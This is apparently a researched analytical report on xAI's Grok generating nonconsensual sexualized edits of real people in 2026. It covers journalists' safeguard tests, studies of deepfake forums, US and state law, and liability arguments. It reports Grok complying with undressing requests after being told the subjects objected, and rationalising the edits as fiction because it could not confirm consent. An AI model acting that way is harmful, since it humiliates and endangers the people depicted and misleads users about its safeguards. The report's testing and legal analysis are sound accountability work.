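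Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. The test therefore does not show whether Grok would have refused more extreme requests, and a chatbot could make all 74 pictures without breaking xAI's later assurance about refusing "explicit" images of real people. The pictures go against the spirit of X's January announcement, which named bikinis, though the block it described covered only the @Grok account.

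The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and typically returned a warning about nonconsensual content. The Independent does not say how many requests each received. The comparison still counters the argument that no company could have prevented such edits, at least for plain requests, because three competitors were already refusing them with the technology available in January 2026.

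The Reuters test does not show that the rivals are safe against determined users, such as those in the Reddit community devoted to evading AI safeguards. Reuters also did not measure how many harmless edits the three rivals refuse. But a request for a chatbot to humiliate a named colleague is not a borderline case, and a company can refuse it without inconveniencing many honest customers.

### The checks by CBS News and The Verge

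On Monday 26 January, three days after the letter, CBS News uploaded a picture of one of its reporters, with the reporter's consent, and asked Grok to undress the reporter in it. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reports that Grok produced images of the reporter in a transparent bikini, both in the free standalone app and in the Grok tool available to verified users inside X.

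CBS ran the check from a device in Britain, then through connections that appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. The British result is the most damaging for xAI, because Britain was the only place where X was known to have promised a geoblock, and the geoblock evidently did not stop this edit inside X that day.

Grok added that it did not know who the person was and had not confirmed their consent, so it treated the edit as fiction. This explanation may not reflect any instruction from xAI. If it does describe how the system worked, Grok might have protected celebrities it recognised but would have treated private people, whom no chatbot could be expected to recognise, as fictional.

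CBS tested far less than Reuters did. It used one person's photograph and did not say how many attempts it made, so the failure rate in its test is unknown. CBS adds the location and the finding that the tools inside X failed too, not just the app.

The Verge, a technology news site, found another gap when it tested Grok after X's announcement. A reporter uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Grok did so for free in the app, on the website and through the chatbot in X, and the website did not require an account. Engadget reported the finding under the title *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

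xAI may have tuned its filters mainly to pictures of women, who made up most of the victims in January. The Verge's test cannot establish that, since it involved one man. The Reuters results count against any claim that women were fully protected, because Grok put at least one woman in a bikini after a reporter had said that nobody had asked her. But six of the nine Reuters reporters were men, and The Independent does not break the results down by sex. If Grok did treat men and women differently, a test with mostly female subjects would have produced a lower rate.

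### What each side was measuring

xAI's defenders and its critics were often talking about different quantities. The number of abusive images that a tool makes depends on how many people ask and on how often the tool complies. For the @Grok account, both had fallen. AI Forensics could observe this because the account's posts are public. For private use, Reuters measured only how often Grok complied. At the second batch's rate, 100 such requests a day would yield 67 pictures and 100,000 would yield 67,000, and no outsider knew which figure was nearer the truth.

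Critics could not show that private production was large, because only xAI had the figures and it did not publish them. But the lack of activity on the public account did not show that private production was small.

The two kinds of image also do different harm. A stranger could, on a whim, get @Grok to post an edited image under a woman's photograph, as happened to Julie Yukari, and the audience was part of the appeal. The restrictions ended most of this, so a woman who posted holiday photographs on X and whom nobody in particular was targeting faced much less risk in February than in the first week of January.

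The restrictions did much less for a woman whose former boyfriend, colleague or classmate had her photograph. He did not need the @Grok account and might have preferred to avoid it. He could make the picture privately, then send it to people she knew or threaten to. The Reuters scenario in which the reporter claimed to want a picture of a London colleague for an office joke is an example. A woman in this position may not learn of the image until somebody shows it to her, and in the meantime there is no public post for her to report.

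Sexual images of children are criminal even if nobody shares them, so a company cannot justify concentrating on publication by arguing that images nobody else sees do little harm. That argument has some force for images of adults, because a private picture is more like a private fantasy than a post with an audience is. But the maker can publish the file at any moment, and the person in it has no way of knowing whether that will happen.

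Regulators also looked at different versions of Grok, partly because their powers differ. When the European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, a spokesperson told CBS News that it covered Grok's integration into X and not the standalone app, because the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to designated platforms. AI Forensics warned that this gave the company a reason to fix the problem on X while leaving the same capability available on Grok's own site. The attorneys general had asked about every version of Grok. Across all those versions, the January restrictions had dealt with the most visible part of the problem and left much of the rest.

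### Whether users move to other tools

People who can no longer get an image from Grok may get it elsewhere. If nearly all of them did, restricting Grok would change where the images come from but hardly reduce their number. Musk partly made this point when he complained that other apps could produce such images.

The closest evidence concerns the closure of a forum. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later the forum Mr. Deepfakes shut down after a service provider cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) tracked activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on the anonymous message board 4chan and two other sites, which it calls Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

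To estimate how much activity these sites would have seen without the two events, they built a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections for each deepfake section, choosing the weights so that the average matched the deepfake section's activity before the events. They projected this "synthetic control" forward and measured how far the real section departed from it. To judge whether the gap might be chance, they repeated the procedure for each of the other sections, as though the events had targeted that one. A gap is convincing if it stands out from all the gaps found for the other sections.

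| Site and section | Average change in weekly posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |

The first three sections each had the most extreme result of all those compared. The p-value for 4chan is higher only because the comparison had ten sections, so the lowest possible value was one in ten. From a sample of 1,000 opening posts, the researchers estimated that 86% of threads on the 4chan board were requests for AI-made sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

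Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites. Their data better support the claim that demand did not fall, because they counted posts and contributors but did not follow individual users from the closed forum to the others. Mr. Deepfakes had held 48,734 posts after about seven years, an average of about 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that. The forum may have been busier than average at the end, but migration alone can hardly explain a rise of this size.

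General growth in AI tools could also explain the increase. The comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, so they would not reflect a boom limited to AI-made images, and the method would attribute such a boom to the law and the closure. Activity on Website A also began to outpace the comparison sections in mid-March, before either event and around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. In April, an incident took 4chan offline for eleven days. The researchers discuss both the early divergence and the outage, and the increase on Website A persists when they move the starting date back to March.

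Older cases also suggest that activity moves elsewhere after a ban or closure. Mr. Deepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research showing that advertisements on offshore sites increased within months of two large sex-advertising sites closing in 2018. But they also cite studies in which a ban reduced activity on the platform that imposed it, so relocation is common but not inevitable.

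A second study shows what was available outside Grok just after the restrictions. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts made on the same 4chan board from 27 January to 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. Most came from models that anyone can download and use without a company's filter. One family of such models accounted for over 42% of the images and another for two-thirds of the videos. About 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites.

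None of that production depends on xAI, so changes to Grok will not end it. It was also far smaller than Grok's output on X. The 4chan total comes to about 590 items a day, while the @Grok account averaged 200,000 sexualized images a day in early January. Even if every item on the board had come from former Grok users, it would have replaced about 0.3% of the earlier volume. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the 4chan material was explicit and much of Grok's was not. Cui and colleagues began collecting data only after the restrictions, so their figures cannot show whether any former Grok users moved to 4chan.

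The two groups of users probably differ as well. People who post requests on a deepfake forum sought it out, and they are likely to look for another when it closes. Most of those who tagged Grok at the New Year had apparently not bothered with the niche undressing tools that had existed for years. Demand that appears within days when something becomes free and easy will probably shrink when it becomes difficult. Much of the abuse that the restrictions stopped on X therefore likely did not move elsewhere, though nobody has measured the share.

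For those who did want to continue, the nearest substitute was xAI's own Grok app or website, which was free at the time. xAI cannot control 4chan, but it could have closed its own alternative on the day it restricted the public account.

### The position in late 2026

The January tests show only how Grok behaved that month. By 19 March, xAI required a subscription for Grok Imagine on the app and the website, so some of the free edits that CBS News and The Verge obtained were probably no longer available. The filters may have changed too, so 67% is not a reliable estimate of Grok's failure rate in December 2026.

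Later findings show that Grok's filters still failed sometimes, but not how often. The deepfakes that Wired found on grok.com in June may have been old, but the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still generating banned material. Even one failure in a million requests would matter if it produced a sexual image of a child.

In a statement on 23 November, reported by Silverman, the company said that people made the material by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may describe many users by the autumn, but it is a poor description of January, when, according to AI Forensics, Grok made the public images in response to simple requests, and when the Reuters reporters told it that their subjects objected. xAI also described what it designed the protections to do but gave no figure for what they achieve.

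One outside organisation does receive regular information about abuse of Grok, including private use. xAI sends reports of AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such tips in the United States. According to Dupré, the center says that xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its tips useless. Better reports would help the police, but the number of reports would still be hard to use as a measure of how well the filters work, because it rises both when more people abuse Grok and when xAI gets better at catching them.

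The lawsuits may produce firmer figures. Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and failing to disclose known risks, according to Silverman. To prove that, the state has good reason to demand xAI's internal records of how many requests for such images Grok received on each of its services after 14 January, and how many it refused.

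## Which images the law forbids and which must be removed

In January, Reuters reporters got Grok to generate 74 sexualized pictures of themselves and one another. Publishing most of them would probably not have broken the main federal law on intimate images, because none showed full nudity. That law is largely limited to nudity and sexual acts, but the attorneys general had asked xAI to block images of people in bikinis, underwear or suggestive poses as well. The gap matters because X promised to geoblock revealing images only "where it's illegal", and the federal duty to remove images on request, in force since May 2026, covers only images that the law counts as intimate.

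### What the Take It Down Act covers

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

The Act uses the definition of an *intimate visual depiction* from a 2022 federal statute that lets victims sue people who share such pictures. A picture qualifies if it shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or the uncovered nipple of a girl or woman past puberty. It also qualifies if it shows the person in sexually explicit conduct, or with sexual fluids on or coming from their body. A picture of a fully dressed woman therefore qualifies only if it shows such conduct or fluids.

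The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defines a *digital forgery* as an intimate visual depiction that someone created or altered with software, AI or other technology, and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. Because the test concerns how the picture looks, it excludes an obvious cartoon but probably covers an edit that the @Grok account posted under the original photograph, even though everyone in the thread knew the edit was fake.

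To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person published it knowingly, and also that:

- the adult shown did not consent to its publication
- the adult had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm or caused it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm

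The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For a forgery of a minor, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse anyone.

The offence is publishing, so someone who has Grok undress a colleague and keeps the file without sharing it does not commit it. Sending the picture to one other person is less clear, because the Act does not define "publish", as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes. A court could decide that the word means making something public, which would exclude a direct message, and judges tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. However, at least one federal court has read the word more broadly in another context. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to frighten or extort the woman in it is a separate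 offence with a maximum sentence of 18 months, whether or not the threat is carried out.

### Four edits under federal and state law

State laws differ in which body parts they list and whom they regulate. New York makes it a crime to share an intimate image, including one created or altered digitally, with intent to harm the person shown. The image must show naked genitals, or a naked pubic area, anus or female nipple. The Texas penal code adds naked buttocks to a similar list. Texas also passed a law in 2025 on the tools themselves. It makes the owner of a website or app liable for a nudified image if the owner knew that the person did not consent, or failed to take the image down promptly after learning of it, according to *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026).

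Minnesota went furthest. Under Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in effect from 1 August 2026, the owner of a website, app or program must not let users "nudify" a picture. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to that identifiable person. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from an older statute on sexual offences, Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), which lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, without requiring any of them to be naked.

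The table applies these laws to four kinds of realistic edit, each made from a photograph of a clothed person who did not consent. The Minnesota column gives the law as written, although a federal appeals court put that law on hold in October.

| Edit | Take It Down Act | New York | Texas | Minnesota's tool ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude of an adult | Covered if published | Covered if shared to cause harm | Covered | Covered as soon as the tool makes it |
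| Adult in an opaque bikini | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, except perhaps a thong | Probably covered |
| Adult in transparent clothing | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Covered |
| Child in an opaque bikini | Not covered; child pornography law may apply, depending on the pose | Not covered by this law | Not covered by these laws, except perhaps a thong | Probably covered |

The nude is the easy case, though even here the federal crime depends on publication.

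The attorneys general and federal law differ most clearly on images that put a woman in an opaque bikini. Such an image takes away her control over how her body appears, but it shows none of the uncovered body parts listed in the federal definition. Changing her pose to a suggestive one does not bring the image under that definition unless the pose amounts to sexually explicit conduct.

Whether Minnesota law forbids an edited image depends on what the original photograph showed. If a woman wore a long dress, an edit that puts her in a bikini newly shows her inner thighs and probably part of her breasts. If she wore shorts, her thighs were already visible, and xAI could argue that her breasts were already "depicted" under her shirt. The state rejects such a narrow reading and argues in its main court filing on the law, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition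 to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that the ban covers an edit that puts a fully clothed person in a speedo.

CBS News obtained pictures of a reporter in a transparent bikini. Whether the law applies to such pictures depends on whether a nipple that shows through fabric is "uncovered". The law's purpose suggests that it is, because the victim is just as exposed, but the wording suggests otherwise. Legislators can explicitly include see-through fabric, as in an unrelated Minnesota statute on material harmful to minors. Minnesota Legislature's *617.292 DEFINITIONS* defines nudity as showing certain parts "with less than a fully opaque covering". Congress did not include similar language. A prosecutor could reasonably bring such a case, but would have to expect a dispute over the meaning of "uncovered".

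The Take It Down Act's offence involving minors changes what prosecutors must prove about intent but not what the picture must show, so an ordinary bikini edit of a 14-year-old falls outside it. Federal child pornography law, which carries much heavier sentences, may still apply. It covers pictures altered to make an identifiable minor appear to engage in sexually explicit conduct, which includes the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. In *United States v. Knox* (1994), a federal appeals court held that such an exhibition does not require nudity. The case concerned videos of girls in swimwear, leotards and underwear, in which the camera lingered on the groin.

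An edit that puts a girl in a bikini without changing her pose is therefore probably not federal CSAM, though it may be if it also makes the pose sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) included both kinds in its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of apparent children, so that figure is not a count of federal crimes.

A 2026 Canadian amendment uses the phrase "nearly nude", which fits a string bikini far better than "uncovered" does. Courts would have to decide whether a one-piece swimsuit or a leotard is nearly nude, and Grok was still making pictures of women in those garments after the January block.

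### What "where it's illegal" amounts to

When X announced the geoblock in January, Minnesota's ban did not yet exist. Neither the federal Act nor the New York law made a plain bikini edit of an adult illegal, and the Texas laws would have covered one only in unusual cases. Even for full nudes, the federal crime is publishing the picture, not generating it. A company that read these laws strictly could have kept its promise in those states while blocking almost nothing.

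X may have read these laws more broadly, but an attorney general who wanted bikini edits blocked could not rely on the geoblock to do it.

Grok changed in Minnesota after the state's ban took effect, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), and the judge hearing xAI's challenge took the changes into account. xAI had told the court that it could deactivate the image-editing feature selectively. The company can evidently adjust Grok for a single state when it faces a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

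On 2 October the appeals court put the ban on hold. Under its "where it's illegal" standard, xAI's reason to treat Minnesotans differently ended that day, although the harm to them had not changed.

A block based on the user's location may not satisfy a state law of this kind. Minnesota's statute lets the person in the picture sue for up to three times the actual damages, and gives its courts jurisdiction if either party lives in the state. If someone in Wisconsin used Grok to undress a woman from Minneapolis in a photo, she could try to sue in Minnesota, but a block on Minnesota users would not have stopped the edit.

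X's written rules prohibit more than the law does. In April, its Safety account wrote that X prohibits "using our tools to undress real people", with no mention of location, according to WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026). If xAI enforced that rule everywhere, it would have little need for a geoblock on edits of real people.

### The free-speech objection to a wider ban

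A government can ask a company to refuse bikini edits, but the First Amendment limits what it may ban. xAI relied on the First Amendment when it sued Minnesota on 27 July, five days before the state's ban took effect.

xAI did not dispute that a state may forbid people to *distribute* AI-made nudes of real people without their consent, but it objected to how much else the law covers. The statute has no exception for consent, so it applies even to a picture that the person shown wanted or made. It also covers body parts that people routinely display in public. It does not protect a company that tries in good faith to prevent such images. It has no exception for political or artistic work either. One of xAI's examples was an edit that turns a male politician into a satirical, shirtless strongman.

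Some people who dislike xAI agree. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) wrote that nudifying apps and Grok's bikini edits deserve social shunning, but called the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad". However, the ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, supported the bill in February (*HF 1606*, 2026).

Minnesota's law is harder to defend if it restricts speech because of its content. The state would then generally have to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, while a law that ignores content faces an easier test. Minnesota argues that it regulates a tool's function, not any picture's message, much as a ban on lock picks does not ban reading what is behind the lock. This argument is strained because whether a tool breaks the law depends on what its pictures show.

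The state is more persuasive on swimwear. It points out that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, while a clothed person whom software depicts in one does not. The same amount of skin can be harmless in the first picture and degrading in the second. That answers the complaint about body parts that people show in public, at least where the person depicted objects.

It does not answer the complaint about consent. The state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one without AI. But under the state's reading, an online shop that let customers see themselves in a swimsuit could also be breaking the law, and a customer cannot photograph herself in a swimsuit she has not bought.

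Minnesota says that parody is exempt because the law covers only realistic images, which protects an obviously absurd picture. The state also says that anyone can still make the strongman picture by hand, since the ban does not apply to tools that require a user's technical skill. That effectively concedes that the law would bar Grok from making a realistic version.

Anyone challenging a statute on its face must show that its invalid applications outweigh its valid ones, and Minnesota also argues that xAI has not done so. The state quotes xAI's complaint, which listed 50,000 suspended accounts, more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and 244 arrests, all in 2026. xAI offered no comparable count of the lawful pictures that the ban would prevent. The figures show that illegal use was common, but not how much of it involved undressing edits of adults,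 which are the disputed part.

The objection is strong against the way Minnesota's ban is worded, but much weaker against the idea of a wider ban. A legislature could forbid people to publish realistic, sexualized edits that show someone in swimwear without their consent, require proof that the publisher knew the person had not consented, and exempt matters of public concern. The Congressional Research Service reports that the highest courts of six states, including Minnesota and Texas, have upheld laws with similar limits. But those laws concerned more intimate pictures, so a court might demand stronger proof of harm before applying the same reasoning to bikini images.

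The courts have not settled the dispute over Minnesota's ban. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it while the case continued. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", and his view that a company which truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. MPR News (2026) reported that he also called the constitutional issues "complex". Four weeks later, the appeals court granted xAI the order he had refused. Its ruling was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

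### The duty to remove images within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required any platform that mainly hosts users' content to let people report intimate images of themselves. The person shown, or a representative, must send a signed request with the image's location, their contact details, and a statement of their good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies".

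The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. A platform that breaches it faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Minnesota's maximum penalty is more than nine times that amount.

The Act's removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while its criminal section lists digital forgeries (deepfakes) separately. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that a court might therefore conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes. Platforms probably must remove them, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Excluding deepfakes would also make little sense in a law that Congress passed partly in response to them.

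The duty still does not cover an ordinary bikini edit. If Ashley St. Clair reported one today, X could remove it or leave it up without violating the Act. In January, X told her that some of the pictures broke no rule. For borderline pictures, such as those showing transparent clothing, the Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith because it appears unlawful, even if it turns out to be lawful. Doubt about the word "uncovered" is therefore a poor reason for X to leave a picture online. Critics of the Act worry that this protection may lead platforms to remove legitimate pictures, with no guaranteed appeal for the people who posted them.

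It is also uncertain whether the duty applies to xAI's own site, grok.com. X is plainly a forum for users' posts. xAI could argue that grok.com is mainly a chatbot, although users publish pictures there whenever they share a link. The Act also covers services that host nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business, but the FTC would find that harder to prove against a general chatbot.

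### What stayed online, and what the FTC has done

None of this bound X when the attorneys general wrote, almost four months before the deadline.

CCDH's sample included 29 pictures of apparent children that were still public on 15 January, which suggests that about 6,700 such pictures remained on X at that date, with a sampling range of roughly 4,300 to 9,100. Many may have been swimwear pictures that federal law does not forbid, but X could delete pictures its own chatbot had posted even if no statute required it.

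The deepfakes of famous women that WIRED found on grok.com in June were worse because they included explicit images and videos. Neither X nor xAI immediately answered WIRED's questions, but IBTimes UK reported that the material disappeared from the site soon after the inquiry, and that X removed links to it for breaking its rules.

The quick removal shows that xAI could take the pictures down once somebody pointed them out. It does not prove that xAI breached the Act, even though the removal duty was already in force. A journalist's inquiry is not a request from the person pictured, and WIRED's findings don't establish that any of the women had sent one. The Act is weak here because a platform can host an explicit forgery for months without breaching the removal duty if the person pictured doesn't know it exists.

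The FTC has approached X cautiously so far. In the week before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to X and 14 other companies, including Meta, Reddit and TikTok (FTC, 2026). According to The Dallas Express, X introduced reporting tools for the new duty and told users it had invested in automation and outside partners to find known images. The agency was firmer with 12 "nudify" websites, which it accused of having no removal process. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) noted that the agency did not name them.

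No FTC case against X over image removal appears to have become public by early December 2026. X could have been complying, few victims could have complained, or an investigation could still have been confidential. Without figures on how many removal requests X received and how quickly it acted, the absence of a case is weak evidence of how well the company handled them.

### Why copies are hard to remove

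The 48-hour rule works best when there is only one picture, it is posted in one place, and its subject knows about it, but many victims are not in that position. Minnesota's memorandum describes a woman whose Instagram photographs someone turned into fakes and posted on several pornography sites. She did not find out for more than seven months, and by then each picture had hundreds of thousands of views.

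Even a victim who acts at once must send each platform a separate request. Suppose copies have reached ten sites, and each site has a 90% chance of removing its copy when asked. The chance that all ten disappear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that she finds all ten copies and that no one posts the picture again.

The word "identical" narrows the duty further. If somebody crops the picture, adds a caption or changes the background with another AI tool, a platform can argue that the result is a different image and needs a new request. The Record reported that the FTC told the 12 nudify sites that cooperation between platforms can limit circulation, and that they should number each request so victims can track it. Such cooperation helps with sites that want to comply, but does nothing about a foreign site that ignores the FTC or a private group chat whose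 members never report one another.

A woman who testified to Minnesota's legislature had learned that a friend of twenty years had made pornographic fakes of her and more than 80 other women. She said she would have to tell prospective employers about the images because she did not know where they were. The state cites such cases to argue that the harm begins when the tool makes the picture, and in its memorandum it compares laws on sharing to "setting out buckets" under a leak. The comparison undervalues removal, which reduces how many people see an image, but it explains why the attorneys general listed stopping Grok from making the pictures first and deleting them second.

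## Whether the company or its users are responsible

If the harm begins when a tool makes the picture, as Minnesota argues, someone is responsible for making it as well as for sharing it. In every undressing edit, a user supplies a photograph and a few words, and xAI's model generates the new picture. xAI regards the user as the offender, to be suspended by the company and prosecuted by the state. The attorneys general hold that a company that builds, markets and distributes a tool with weak safeguards is responsible for the predictable result.

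The company and its users can both be responsible. Under ordinary American negligence law, a stranger's crime does not excuse a company if the company's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant attacked by a burglar, and the burglar is still guilty of a crime. The attorneys general accept that the users are guilty. xAI told Canada's privacy regulator that users are "primarily" responsible, which allows for some responsibility on xAI's part, but the company's public statements don't mention any.

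### How far blaming the users goes

xAI's position is strongest on sexual images of children. Anyone who knowingly requests them is attempting a serious crime, and the company has acted against some of these people itself. It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The South Carolina man it sued in July had been arrested earlier in the year with three others on charges of sexually exploiting a minor, as Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported for CNN.

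xAI accused him of breaking its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into explicit ones. That is a claim about a contract, so the company can win it without proving a crime. But to bring the case, xAI had to allege that Grok made the pictures, and people suing xAI can quote the allegation.

The argument that users are responsible is weaker for images of adults. In its statement of 23 November, xAI wrote that "attempting to create this material is a serious crime", referring to both sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people made without their consent. That is correct for images of minors but often wrong for images of adults, because the Take It Down Act punishes publication and does not cover an ordinary bikini edit. If only users who committed a crime were responsible, nobody would be responsible for many of the January pictures.

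The police also could not have investigated every request made in early January, even if each had been a crime. In its complaint against Minnesota, xAI counted 244 arrests in 2026, and some of the users were anonymous or abroad. xAI could have prevented most of the edits by changing one system. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which here is plainly xAI.

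The attorneys general wrote in their letter that Grok made the abuse possible with "the click of a button", as Kelley Drye noted. Someone who spends an evening faking a nude in an image editor does nearly all the work themselves, but when a user types "put her in a bikini", the company's model does nearly all of it.

### Section 230 and pictures that a company's own model makes

The best-known legal protection for American internet companies is Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on X, the victim can sue the user but generally not X.

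The protection applies even when the service has been warned. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone anonymously posted a man's phone number and falsely claimed he was selling T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. He complained to America Online repeatedly, but new posts kept appearing. A federal appeals court ruled against him because he was trying to hold the company liable for what another person had written.

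Section 230 protects a company only for content provided by "another" party, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a different appeals court considered a website that required people looking for a flatmate to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children. The court asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. It ruled that the site was not protected for those questions, because it had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but was protected for an open comment box where users wrote whatever they liked.

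That test probably favours the attorneys general when applied to Grok. The user provides a lawful photograph and an instruction, but xAI's model generates the nude body that makes the result unlawful. xAI could answer that Grok, like the comment box, is a neutral tool that makes nothing until a user asks, and that the user chose the unlawful feature. This argument is stronger for a chatbot that rewords a user's own text, because an undressing edit adds something that was in neither the photograph nor the request.

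Several influential people have taken the same view, though their remarks do not bind courts. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and is not protected. The court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces.

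The answer may also depend on where the picture appeared. The table gives a probable reading of the statute, because the courts have not settled how it applies to generated images.

| What happened | Who provided the disputed content | Protection under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts on X a fake made with an unrelated program | The user | Strong for X |
| A user makes an edit in the Grok app and posts it on X | The user and xAI's model | Arguable for X, weak for xAI |
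| The @Grok account posts an edit in reply to a request | xAI's model, at a user's request | Weak for both companies |
| X announces that Grok refuses such edits | X | None |

X could also argue that, because it and xAI are legally separate companies, even the @Grok account's pictures came from "another" provider, xAI. A judge might be reluctant to let one owner gain immunity by dividing a product between two companies. Still, the possibility of this argument helps explain why Virginia and Oregon sued both.

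Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, but it overrides state laws that conflict with it, so it matters most to state attorneys general and victims.

### Claims about a defective design

A victim can also avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of the product. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a car crash sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. They said it encouraged teenagers to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. The appeals court let the case continue because the claim concerned what Snap had built and did not depend on anything users had posted.

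In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. There is good evidence that xAI could foresee the risk. A reporter described undressing edits in May 2025, and advocacy groups warned regulators about Grok Imagine that August.

There is also good evidence that an alternative design was possible. Three rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted in the Reuters test, and the share of revealing pictures from the @Grok account fell by more than four-fifths within days of xAI's changes. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff cite a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, because that would discourage companies from making repairs. She may still cite it to show that the repair was feasible, if the company disputes that. xAI would therefore be unwise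 to argue in court that nobody could have stopped the edits.

Design claims still face two obstacles. First, product liability law developed for physical goods, and judges disagree about whether it covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the maker of a chatbot that a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide, but that was an early ruling by one trial judge. Second, product liability mainly compensates people for physical harm and damaged property, and most of the women in the January pictures suffered humiliation and fear.

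### Why the states chose consumer protection law

A consumer protection case depends on the company's own conduct towards its customers. If X says that Grok blocks certain edits but Grok makes them, the state can call the statement deceptive, regardless of who requested the edits. Section 230 does not protect the statement because X made it. The state also doesn't have to decide whether software is a product, or find a victim willing to testify.

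Virginia has already won an early ruling of this kind. In 2025, a Richmond court refused to dismiss the state's suit against TikTok, which was brought under the same consumer protection act. According to the Virginia Attorney General's *Richmond City Circuit Court Rejects TikTok’s Request to Dismiss Case*, the judge held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claims. TikTok had, if anything, a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than a company whose own model generates the images, because users make most of TikTok's videos. The ruling only allowed Virginia's case to continue and does not bind other judges, but the state has now sued Musk's companies in the same city.

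Treating the problem as consumer deception has two weaknesses. First, a company can cure a deception by correcting the statement. If xAI announced that Grok sometimes undresses real people in images, it would be harder to accuse the company of misleading anyone, but Grok would be no safer. Second, the law protects people as consumers. A woman who has never used X has not relied on the company's assurances, but she suffers as much as an account holder if Grok undresses her.

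### California and Arizona

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on 14 January, before the coalition wrote its letter, and urged xAI to act at once "to ensure this goes no further", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported. X announced its block and geoblock that evening. Two days later Bonta still sent a cease-and-desist letter, which gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing.

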